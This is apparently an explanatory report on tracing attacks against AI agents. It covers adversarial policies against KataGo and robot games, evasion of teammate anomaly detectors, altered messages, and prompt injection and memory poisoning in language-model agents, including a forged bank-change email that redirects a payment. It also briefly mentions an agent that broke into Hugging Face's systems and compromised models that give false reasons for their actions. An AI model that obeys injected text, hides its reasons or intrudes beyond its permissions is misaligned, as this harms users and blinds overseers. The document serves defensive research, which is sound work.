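To compute $Y(w,c)$, the investigator makes the robot take the wrong turn and then forces it to take the later actions from the clean run. The original corridor robot then drives straight on, as it would in a clean run, and still falls. Suppose another robot could drive safely down the passage, but the unfamiliar reading (4, 1) makes it turn again, onto a staircase at the side.

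| | $Y(w,w)$ | $Y(w,c)$ | $Y(c,c)$ | Through later actions | Through the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot that turns again | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Protecting reading 4 would save both robots. The robot that turns again would also benefit from training in unfamiliar places. For the original robot, the zero in the column for later actions means only that the attack didn't change those actions. A different later action could still have helped, since reversing at step 5 would have prevented the fall.

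The investigator has to apply the formula to the agent's wrong action, not to the false reading. A false reading affects the world only through what the agent does, so the formula would count even the initial wrong action as a response. The instructions in a demonstration by Triantafyllou and colleagues worked the same way. A language model gave them to two agents in a grid world, and one agent picked up a pink object. Making this agent pick up a green one instead changed the total reward by the same amount as making the language model request the green one. But the agent's own action worked partly through the environment, while the instruction worked entirely through the agents' responses, because the language model could not act on the environment directly.

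One study ran its main experiments in a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, an AI system recommends a treatment and a clinician can override it. In one case where treatment failed, it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had made a different decision at step 10. Of this effect, 45.6% came through later decisions by the AI and the clinician, and 54.4% through the patient's condition.

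Across 600 failed treatments, Triantafyllou and colleagues found 8,728 alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The sum of the effects through the AI alone and through the clinician alone differed from the effect through both by up to 95%. Using Shapley values to divide the effect between the two decision-makers removed the discrepancy. In an analysis of 437 actions, a few states usually accounted for most of the effect that passed through the patient's condition. If attacks behave similarly, an investigator may need to reconstruct only a few states accurately.

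When several agents interact, restoring one agent's input may prevent a failure only because another agent then reacts differently. In the sepsis tests in *Agent-Specific Effects*, nearly 40% of the AI's most effective alternative actions had a very large effect through the clinician's responses alone, even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly often. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in systems of language-model agents, where a small error can spread through later rounds until its origin is hard to see.

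### What replay needs from the log and the simulator

An investigator can replay a run only if someone saved enough information at the time. For an agent like the corridor robot, the log should contain the following:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The full state of the environment shortly before the attack | To start the replay from the same situation |
| The readings the agent received, and an independent measurement of the same quantities | To know what value to restore |
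| The policy's weights and the contents of its memory | To reproduce its response to a restored reading |
| Its action probabilities and the actions the motors carried out | To infer the noise in its choices and notice altered commands |
| The noise, stored separately for each step and variable | To hold chance events fixed |
| The actions of other agents | To hold them fixed or model their reactions |

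A single random seed may not be enough to reproduce the noise in a simulated run. If the robot takes a different path, the simulator may need an extra random number, and every later event gets a number meant for something else. Storing the noise by step and variable avoids this. A physical robot's log can't contain all the noise, so the investigator has to infer some of it and rely on a causal model.

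Errors in the simulator can lead to high confidence in a wrong verdict. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated sepsis treatments by a policy that performed well. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, learned a model from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on that model. Counterfactual replay suggested that the new policy would have done better than the original, but it did worse when they ran it in the true simulator.

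In 10% of the treatments, the patient died but the model predicted that they would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these cases. The new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data and had learned that patients whose other vital signs are normal usually go home once treatment stops, so all five replays ended in a discharge.

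Checking that the simulator reproduces the recorded run would not have exposed the error, because the investigator infers the noise from that record. The replay therefore matches the record up to the changed action even if the model is poor. A better test uses separate runs that pass through the states the restored run would visit. For the corridor robot, these are ordinary clean runs past cell 4, which are easy to collect. Suppose the robot falls on a wet floor beyond cell 4 in half of these runs, but the simulator models the floor as dry and predicts a failure rate of 0.10 with reading 4 restored. The true rate is then at least 0.50, so restoring reading 4 prevents at most 40 falls per 100 runs, instead of the 80 the simulator predicts.

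## What can be traced when the attacker alters no sensor data?

The actions of a rival player, a teammate or a passing car can be enough to make an agent fail. The agent's log then contains only true observations, so an investigator has no false readings to find or correct. Instead, they have to identify which of the other party's actions misled the agent and which of the agent's responses were mistakes.

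### An opponent that wins lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents that control simulated robots in two-player games. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The attacker could not see a victim's weights or change its observations, but could play against it without limit. Because the victim's policy $\pi_v$ stays fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment:

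$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state after both players act, and $T_\alpha$ gives them for the game as the attacker faces it, where the attacker chooses only their own action $a_\alpha$. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find an adversarial policy, and 20 million training steps were enough.

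In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the adversary lies contorted on the ground and never stands up, yet it stops the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but lost 78% of games against the normal opponent, up from 47%.

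Masking works like counterfactual replay, because it changes one input and leaves the rest of the game alone. It shows that the runner fails because of what it sees, not because of physical contact, but it doesn't show which posture at which step was responsible. An investigator could narrow this down by masking the opponent for only part of a game.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result, because opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of these games. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activations of the victim's network during play against a normal opponent. The adversary produced the least likely activations, but the random opponent's were only slightly more likely. In a sumo game between humanoids, even other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's. A detector built on these activations would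 therefore flag many harmless opponents.

When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A newly trained adversary then won by tripping the runner. Masking would probably not protect the runner from this new adversary, because its attack works through contact.

The definition of a compromised decision is also incomplete for these games, because it depends on what the agent would have done "without the attack". For a false sensor reading, that means what it would have done with the correct reading. When the attack comes from an opponent, the comparison could be with a normal opponent, a motionless one, or one hidden from the agent's view, and each choice gives a different list of compromised decisions. In the board game Go, investigators can use a clearer standard by checking whether a move gave up a winning position.

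### When did KataGo lose the game?

Two Go players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

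Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained two adversaries against KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The first won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its final move, but it won only 1.2% of the games.

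Wang and colleagues then tested whether passing caused KataGo's losses. They barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,600 games. This is strong evidence that passing caused the losses, because they disappeared when one kind of decision was changed.

The second adversary trained against KataGo with this rule in place and found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a group of stones that forms a closed loop, then slowly surrounds and captures it. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is already superhuman, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Amateurs can beat the adversary.

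An expert on the team annotated one of the lost games:

| Move | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 10 | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passes 90% |
| 20 | The adversary starts the small group that KataGo will later surround |
| 74 | The adversary starts to encircle KataGo's stones |
| 189 | KataGo misses its last chance to save the loop |
| After 189 | Play continues for another 109 moves, with no chance of recovery |

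KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is a poor guide to when it made the decisive mistake. The estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often only one move before the capture. To find how early the mistake came, Wang and colleagues took two samples of 25 lost games and counted the moves from the last winnable position to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves against KataGo with less search and 8.4 against KataGo with 10 million visits. The collapse therefore probably comes about five to seven moves after the decisive mistake in a typical game, although they did not measure this gap directly. The gap can be much longer. When the team's expert used the same strategy against another KataGo bot, dozens of moves passed between the last winnable position and the capture.

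An alarm triggered by a drop in the agent's estimate would come too late to prevent such a loss, and it would point investigators to the wrong move afterwards. More search helps to some extent. In ten positions that the expert chose as the victim's last chance to win, KataGo had originally played a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight of them. But in five decisive positions that Wang and colleagues took from games KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits. An investigator who relies on the victim's own network can therefore repeat its errors even after a very long search.

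The adversary's network may give better estimates of who is winning. In the passing attack, it predicted a 98.6% win rate, and the adversary won 98.8% of games. In the loop attack, its estimates changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident. An investigator with enough recorded attacks could train a separate network on them to find the turning point, but this only works for attacks they already know.

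The start of the attack is harder to identify. The adversary played poor moves from the beginning, and the trap took shape over more than 150 legal moves. Go suits counterfactual replay because the log contains the full state of the game, so an investigator could replace move 74 with an ordinary move and let both programs continue. But the adversary could start the encirclement later and still win, so the replay might not show whether move 74 contributed to the original loss. The same problem arises with any attacker who has a backup plan.

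### The error inside KataGo's network

To study the misjudgement, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions by changing or moving one or two stones to break the loop. The best move, the safety of every group and the score (to within a point) stayed the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently, so the loop accounts for the difference.

They then compared the network's activations for the two positions in each pair. Earlier layers showed no clear pattern, but a few channels at layer 26 differed across the whole board. These channels differed less when the looped group was safe anyway, and their differences were not unusual when the loop was broken in both positions. The same channels also changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on looped positions.

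David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that information about liberties may spread through the network from stone to stone and, around a loop, come back to where it started. If the network can't detect that it has already counted a liberty, it counts the same one repeatedly and rates the group as very safe. The activations fit this explanation but don't confirm it. Wang and colleagues caution that the channels at layer 26 may reflect an error that arises earlier, and they left experiments that alter the channels to future work.

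### New versions of the same attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of KataGo's training games from looped positions. The original adversary soon stopped beating versions that used a moderate amount of search. With further training, the adversary's win rate recovered to 47% against a May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo, as well as a version they had trained for nine rounds against a steadily improving adversary.

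| Defended version | Visits per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | KataGo gives away two stones | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | loop | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | larger loop | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | elongated loop | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | loop around a very small group | 42% |

Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. It too lost to loop attacks, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. They suspect that the vulnerability comes from training only by self-play.

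The variation among the loops matters most for locating an attack. People find the differences subtle, but the defended networks did not transfer what they had learned from one kind of loop to the next. A detector trained on recorded attacks could well fail in the same way, missing any kind of loop that was not in its training data.

When developers look for such weaknesses first, access to their own agent's internals gives them an advantage. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (*White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) let adversaries in a simulated football game observe the victim's internal activations. These adversaries did as well after 5 million training steps as ordinary ones did after 50 million.

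### Judging a teammate by its actions

An attacker can also take over a member of a team. The other members may have no access to its sensors or software, but they can often see what it does. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) trained a recurrent network alongside the team to predict teammates' action probabilities from an agent's own observations. A normality score then measures how well a teammate's actions fit the predictions. Each agent can run this check without a central monitor.

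A simple score of this kind compares how surprising an action is with how surprising the teammate's actions should be on average. If $\hat{p}_t(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$, the excess surprise of the actual action $a_t$ is

$$z_t = -\log \hat{p}_t(a_t) + \sum_a \hat{p}_t(a) \log \hat{p}_t(a)$$

Suppose the corridor robot predicts that its partner will drive on at a doorway with probability 0.80, wait with probability 0.15 and reverse with probability 0.05. The average surprise is 0.61. Subtracting this from each action's surprise gives scores of −0.39 for driving on, 1.28 for waiting and 2.38 for reversing. The subtraction matters when the partner has many equally good options, because every action is then improbable but none is suspicious. The robot can add up the scores with CUSUM, and with the earlier allowance of 1 and threshold of 2.5, the second reversal in a row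 triggers the alarm.

An attacker who knows about the score will prefer harmful actions that look normal. Kazari, Shereen and Dán therefore also trained attackers to do as much damage as possible while keeping the score acceptable, and found that the detector limited the damage. This makes sense for a well-trained team, because its members rarely take harmful actions, so those actions look unusual. The attacker can do more harm undetected when the observer can't see what its teammate sees, because the observer's predictions of the teammate's actions are then vague and few actions look surprising.

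An observer can't tell from a high score why the teammate misbehaved. The teammate could be under the attacker's control, acting on false readings, or avoiding an obstacle that the observer can't see. The disruption can also push healthy agents into unfamiliar situations, where their actions become hard to predict. The first agent to raise suspicion is therefore a better suspect than the one with the highest score.

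Even when the investigator has found the right agent, the team may have failed only because it lost a useful member. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to an earlier attack on teams. They found that making just one member act randomly could greatly increase the failure rate. An investigator can separate the two effects by replaying the episode with the compromised agent acting randomly. Any further harm in the recorded run comes from what the attacker made it do. (Dividing responsibility among the agents then raises the problems of backup plans and joint causes discussed earlier.)

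### Altered messages between agents

Teams often share information in messages, and an attacker who can intercept these doesn't need to control a teammate. The receiver's own sensor data remain correct, but the message is a false input. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied how an attacker with full knowledge of the agents' networks would choose which messages to alter. For agent $i$ with observation $o_i$, they score the message from agent $j$ by

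$$P(o_i, j) = \sum_k \left| J_m(o_i, j)_k \right|$$

where $J_m(o_i, j)_k$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to entry $k$ of the message. The attacker alters the highest-scoring messages, picks the agent whose top messages have the largest total and strikes only when this total exceeds a threshold.

The attack was the most damaging in half of the thirty scenarios, which included pursuit and traffic games. In that half, it beat the alternatives by an average of 42%. In some scenarios the attacked team did better than the undisturbed one, which suggests that the agents in those scenarios were not well trained.

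Standen and colleagues did not test detection, but a defender could use the same score to shortlist messages for inspection. However, the score is a form of gradient saliency and has the same weaknesses.

An investigator needs the sender's copy of a message to show that it was altered. If the sent and received versions differ, someone changed the message on the way. If they match but the content is false, the fault lies with the sender or its sensors. When agents share their raw observations, a receiver can also check a message against its own view of the same scene. This is harder when the agents have learned their own code for messages, because its entries may have no obvious meaning to check.

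### Attacks by bystanders

Peng and colleagues attacked through neutral agents, which are neither opponents nor teammates of the victims. They trained these agents to damage the victims or delay their task. They tested the attacks in the strategy game StarCraft II and a driving simulator.

| Task | Victims' success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
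| One walker against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The success rates don't show how the neutral agents caused the failures. At the intersection, three hostile cars surrounded a single victim and could have simply blocked its way. A test like Gleave and colleagues' masked runner would help distinguish obstruction from deception.

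Peng and colleagues claim that existing detection methods work only when the attacker manipulates the environment, and that none can detect their attack. Their experiments included defences but no detectors, so they don't test this claim. With CAMP, a defence designed for altered observations, the victim's success rate in the one-soldier task was 6%. With PATROL, which was designed for adversarial opponents, it was 82% in the same task, but only 38% after the attacker retrained.

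The claim is plausible for detectors that look for false inputs. Comparing redundant sensors can't expose a neutral car, because every sensor correctly reports where it is. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's curvature test looks for signs that someone searched for a perturbation, and nobody has perturbed these observations. But the claim is too broad for detectors that look for unusual behaviour. PolicyGuard did well on backdoor triggers formed by an opponent's actions, where the observations were also accurate. That result is a good reason to run the test, though it may not carry over, because nobody trained Peng and colleagues' victims to respond to a trigger.

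The attack itself includes a tool that an investigator could borrow. Peng and colleagues assumed that the attacker learns the result only at the end of an episode, so they trained a recurrent network to divide that result among the steps, using only what the neutral agents observed. Its training loss is

$$L = \left( R_{\text{final}} - \sum_{t} M(o_t) \right)^2$$

where $R_{\text{final}}$ is the attacker's reward at the end and $M(o_t)$ is the share assigned to step $t$. Run on a recorded episode, a network like this could suggest when the bystanders did the most harm. As with EDGE, a high share would only mark a step that predicts failure, and the investigator would still have to replay the episode with the bystanders acting differently at that step.

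## How are attacks traced in agents built on language models?

A language-model agent, such as an assistant that reads a user's email and makes payments, runs in the same loop as the corridor robot. It observes the documents and messages it retrieves and the results its tools return. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a program such as an inbox search or a bank transfer. An attacker can hide instructions in any text the agent retrieves, which is called prompt injection. To trace these attacks, researchers mostly rerun the agent with part of its input changed or have another language model read the log.

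### The agent rereads its whole history

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the agent's input and action at step $t$ as

$$H_t = (T, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

where $T$ is the user's task, and $A_{1:t-1}$ and $O_{1:t-1}$ are all the earlier actions and observations. The original corridor robot used only its latest reading, so a false reading could not affect later choices directly. A language-model agent rereads everything at each step, so one injected sentence can influence any later action. Every step after the injection then has an altered input, and it is more useful to look for the point where the text entered and for the decisions it changed.

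A language model can act as a policy whether or not its developers used reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as a model that learned to produce long chains of reasoning through large-scale reinforcement learning. In the attack experiments below, researchers used general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 as they were, without reinforcement learning on the attacked tasks. These agents therefore have no Q-function, so an investigator can't find critical steps by comparing action values. One project, GraphTracer, did use reinforcement learning, but to train a model that finds faults in other agents' logs.

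### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay this month's invoice from a printing firm, and an attacker has sent an email that appears to come from the firm.

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox for the firm's name | Two emails |
| 2 | Open both emails | A genuine invoice for £1,200, and a false notice that the firm has changed banks, with an instruction to update the supplier record to account 8841 |
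| 3 | Change the supplier record to account 8841 | Record updated |
| 4 | Look up the supplier record | Account 8841 |
| 5 | Pay £1,200 to account 8841 | Payment sent |

The injected text enters at step 2, and the agent sends the payment at step 5. The agent's first compromised decision is to update the record. The payment is also compromised, but only in its account number, since the user did ask for a payment. An investigator who starts from the payment will find that the account number matches the company's records, because the agent has already changed them.

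He and colleagues distinguish control-flow attacks, which add tool calls the user's task doesn't need, from data-flow attacks, which only change the details of calls the task does need. The record update is an extra call, while the payment is a necessary call with a false detail. Data-flow attacks are generally harder to stop, because restricting the agent to the tools it needs doesn't help.

### Testing each tool call with AttriGuard

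Many defences look for text that resembles an instruction, which an attacker can avoid by presenting the instruction as company policy. He and colleagues instead test whether a proposed tool call depends on instructions in untrusted text. Their ideal measure is the control effect of the observations on a call $c$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p(c \mid H_t) - \log p(c \mid H_t^{(0)})$$

Here $H_t^{(0)}$ is a version of the history in which the observations still provide facts but no longer steer the agent. If the agent updates the supplier record with probability 0.9 after the original email and 0.01 after a neutral version, the control effect is $\log 90$, or about 4.5. A call that is equally likely after both versions has a control effect of zero.

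Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, and nobody can remove the steering perfectly, so AttriGuard uses an approximation:

1. A language model rewrites the tool results. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and instructions into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". The strongest setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for an action.
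2. The agent receives the same task and its own past actions, but with the rewritten results, and proposes its next calls again.
3. If this second run produces the same call, the original call goes ahead. If it produces a call to the same tool with different details, a language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If it doesn't use the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and warns the agent.

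The agent still works from the original text because rewriting can lose details the agent needs. When He and colleagues made an agent act on the rewritten results alone, it completed 54% of tasks under attack, compared with 67% when they used the rewriting only as a check.

Keeping past actions fixed prevents harmless differences in planning from building up between the two runs, but it also means AttriGuard has to catch the first compromised decision. In the payment case, AttriGuard would probably block the record update at step 3. If it missed that update, it would probably allow the payment too, because the second run would also include the update and lead to the same account. AttriGuard also doesn't show which observation was responsible, since it rewrites all of them together. An investigator could trace the attack to the email by rewriting one observation at a time.

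He and colleagues tested AttriGuard mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, with 882 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard and MELON detect injected instructions, PromptArmor uses a language model to remove them, and CaMeL plans the agent's actions without looking at outside data. The fixed attacks used four standard templates. The adaptive attacks covered 61 cases. In these, the attacker knew the defence, watched which calls it blocked and had 200 attempts per case.

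| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 16.9% | – |
| PIGuard | 35% | 0.9% | 52% |
| MELON | 54% | 0.3% | 82% |
| PromptArmor | 54% | 0.5% | 30% |
| CaMeL | 38% | 0% | – |
| AttriGuard | 67% | 0% | 7% |

The adaptive results are the most important because MELON and AttriGuard perform almost equally against fixed attacks. Only 4 of the 61 adaptive attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, and raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase that number. With Llama 3.3, 6 of 61 succeeded. These samples are small, and He and colleagues used the strongest rewriting setting in these tests. In a separate test with fixed attacks, the weakest setting let 12% through.

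AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task. It can also block legitimate calls when the agent's behaviour varies between runs, which probably explains why Llama completed about 20% fewer travel tasks with it.

Of 944 attacks, He and colleagues excluded 62. These either needed no tool call or exploited a user's decision to let outside text determine the action. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay whatever account an invoice lists, an attacker could forge the invoice by changing only the account number, and the rewriting would preserve the false number just as it would the true one.

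### Attacks that wait in the agent's memory

Some agents write down lessons from finished tasks and retrieve them for later ones. After the false payment, the assistant might store the lesson "Update supplier records from bank-change notices before paying". This lesson could cause another failure next month, and an investigator who read only that month's log would miss the email that led to it. The lesson works somewhat like poisoned training data, but it is readable text, so an engineer can edit or delete it without retraining the model.

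*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an unverified note equates routine cleanup with clearing an entire workspace. The agent turns the note into a lesson. When a later user asks the agent to remove only temporary files, it deletes project files too.

To test whether a lesson causes harm, Chen and colleagues save the state of the task just before the agent retrieves the lesson. From there, they run the task once with the original lesson and once with a version that keeps the topic but removes the instructions, holding the files, tools and other lessons fixed. A lesson gets a positive attack label if the attack succeeds only with the original, and a positive task-failure label if the user's task succeeds only with the neutral version. The agent may behave differently by chance, so they repeat the comparison. On one benchmark, three pairs of runs gave better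 training labels than one, but four or five did not improve them further.

These replays happen in advance. During a task, ExpGuard scores the risk of each retrieved lesson using a neural network trained on the labels. The network's input is the lesson and a graph of its history, which links it to the actions that produced it and the files those actions read or changed. If the score is high, a language model rewrites the lesson and ExpGuard scores it again. If the risk is still too high, ExpGuard withholds the lesson. An investigator can also follow the links back to the original task and look for the injection there.

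Across three benchmarks and three agent models, ExpGuard flagged 69% to 76% of risky lessons when its threshold was set to flag 10% of harmless ones. The best alternative in each setting flagged 13 to 22 percentage points fewer. Between 7% and 16% of the lessons were risky. At 7%, only about a third of the lessons ExpGuard flagged would be risky, although a harmless lesson that is flagged is usually just rewritten.

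Most of ExpGuard's accuracy doesn't depend on the historical links. On the benchmark MemForm, Chen and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, for which random guessing scores about 0.14. ExpGuard scored 0.714 with the correct links and 0.665 with shuffled ones, while a simpler model that read only the lesson's text scored 0.607.

ExpGuard also reduced the success of three attacks on agents' memories. The success rate of Sleeper Memory Poisoning, which takes effect in a later task, fell from 72% to 18% in one benchmark but only from 53% to 27% in another. None of these attacks was designed specifically to evade ExpGuard, so these tests were less demanding than He and colleagues' adaptive ones.

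### Rerunning the agent from each step

AttriGuard and ExpGuard assess risks before the agent acts. To find which step caused a failure after it happens, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent many times from each step of the log. Each rerun keeps all earlier actions, draws a new action from the same model at that step, and lets the agent continue. The method then compares the share of reruns that fail with the recorded failure.

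Suppose the assistant obeys the false notice in 60% of runs, and always pays whatever account is in the supplier record.

| Rerun from step | Reruns with a wrong payment | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −40 points |
| 2 | 60% | −40 points |
| 3 | 60% | −40 points |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 |

Steps 1 and 2 seem as important as step 3 only because rerunning from them gives the agent another chance at step 3. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step at which the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. Here it correctly selects the record update.

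The rule can fail if the assistant always obeys the notice in the injected email, because redrawing an action leaves that email in place. Every rerun would then end in a wrong payment, and no step would show an effect. The investigator would have to change the email instead, which Causal Agent Replay also allows. The number of reruns can also change which step the rule selects. If the assistant noticed the wrong account at step 5 in 5% of runs, 20 reruns would probably be too few to detect this, and the rule would select step 3. With several hundred reruns, the rule would select step 5, which is the last chance to prevent the payment but not the step where the attack took effect.

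Shah checked the method on small synthetic models with known causes. In a three-step model, the rule found the decisive middle step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The Shapley values, estimated from repeated runs, were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for a third step. The values summed to 0.909, close to the correct 0.91.

That total implies that each redrawn step still goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second and reduces the failure rate by 91 percentage points, while redrawing only the second reduces it by 70. These single-step effects add up to far more than the total effect of both steps, so they can't be treated as shares of the blame.

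There is much less evidence from actual agents. Shah demonstrates the method on a customer-support agent that issues a refund after an injected message, and the method selects the decision to refund. The tools were simulated, and Shah does not report the method's accuracy on a set of real failures. Rerunning a real payment would send real money, so an investigator needs simulated tools that respond realistically.

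### Who&When and ordinary failures

Most of the larger tests of step-level attribution contain no attacker. The best known is Who&When, a benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* that contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent language-model systems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step with the decisive error. They made these judgements after the event, so some labels may be wrong.

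The best early method found the step responsible for a failure in 14.2% of cases. Finding the responsible agent is much easier, because each log involves only a few agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when given the whole log, identified the right agent in 60% of the logs from hand-designed systems but the right step in only 7%. An engineer who relied on those answers would often change the right agent to fix a step that hadn't caused the failure.

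Accuracy is much higher now. The table shows step-level accuracy for methods that do not see the correct answer to the agents' task, with separate figures for systems assembled by an algorithm and systems designed by hand.

| Method | Algorithm-generated systems | Hand-designed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, reading step by step | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| GraphTracer | 44.4% | 28.0% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

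The highest figure comes from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Much of the progress seems to come from better language models, since Opus 5 does well with a simple step-by-step prompt. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims that its newer method has the best step-level accuracy on both kinds of system, but it treats an older method, CHIEF, as the previous best, so its method may not outperform Adaptive Influence Graphs.

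A successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, has more reliable labels. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. The inserted errors were not designed to escape notice.

A method's accuracy on ordinary errors is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on attacks. An injected instruction can be easier to find than an ordinary mistake, because it is text from outside that tells the agent what to do. DriftNet, for example, found nearly all the injections in its tests, which is far better than any result on Who&When. But an attacker who knows how investigators search can disguise the instruction, as in the adaptive attacks on PIGuard and MELON.

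### Following information with GraphTracer

In *GraphTracer*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) argue that investigators should follow the flow of information instead of the order of events. In their example, an agent retrieves outdated data at step 2. Other agents process it correctly at steps 6, 9 and 13, and a contradiction appears only at step 18. An investigator who reads the log in order may blame step 18 instead of step 2.

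GraphTracer builds an information dependency graph. Each node is a piece of information, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the agent used the first to produce the second. The method follows the arrows backwards from the wrong output to collect possible causes. It gives priority to nodes that many others depend on or that lie on many paths to the failure. A node counts as a root cause if correcting it and everything that depends on it would have made the run succeed.

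In the payment case, the arrows lead back from the payment to the supplier record, then to the update, and finally to the false notice. The genuine invoice is also connected to the payment, but correcting it would change nothing.

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to do this tracing. For an answer in the correct format, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-d}$$

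where $r_{\text{source}}$ is 1 if the model names a true root cause and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the number of nodes it would have to add or remove to correct its path from cause to failure. A correct cause with one extra node on the path earns about 0.68. Many of the training examples came from successful runs in which Zhang and colleagues had corrupted an influential piece of information.

On Who&When, GraphTracer found the step more often than AgenTracer, an earlier trained model that does not use a graph. When the models were not given the correct answer, GraphTracer's accuracy was 44% on algorithm-generated systems and 28% on hand-designed ones, compared with 38% and 21% for AgenTracer.

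GraphTracer's weakness in tracing attacks is that it relies on the references in an agent's own output to identify which information the agent used. He and colleagues warn that a compromised model can give false reasons for its actions, so an assistant that obeyed the notice might cite only the invoice. ExpGuard's graph is safer because it takes actions and file changes from the system's own records. It can show that the agent read the email before changing the supplier record, but not that the email caused the change.

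### Searching very long logs

Who&When logs are short. In the algorithm-generated part, half have fewer than about 2,400 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so a model can easily read a whole log at once. Real investigations can involve far more text. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and found evidence on rereading that they had missed before. The agent was the intruder here, but tracing an attack on an agent could require the same kind of search.

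Raj and colleagues found that language models tend to settle on a plausible cause before they have read enough of a long log. Their method, Continual Search, prompts the model three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it has not yet examined. As a control, they prompted the model only to reconsider.

MegaRCA-Mix is a set of 50 failures with a median log length of 286,000 tokens, in which the task is to classify the first error that mattered. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search, but only to 0.479 when the model was asked to reconsider. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either instruction.

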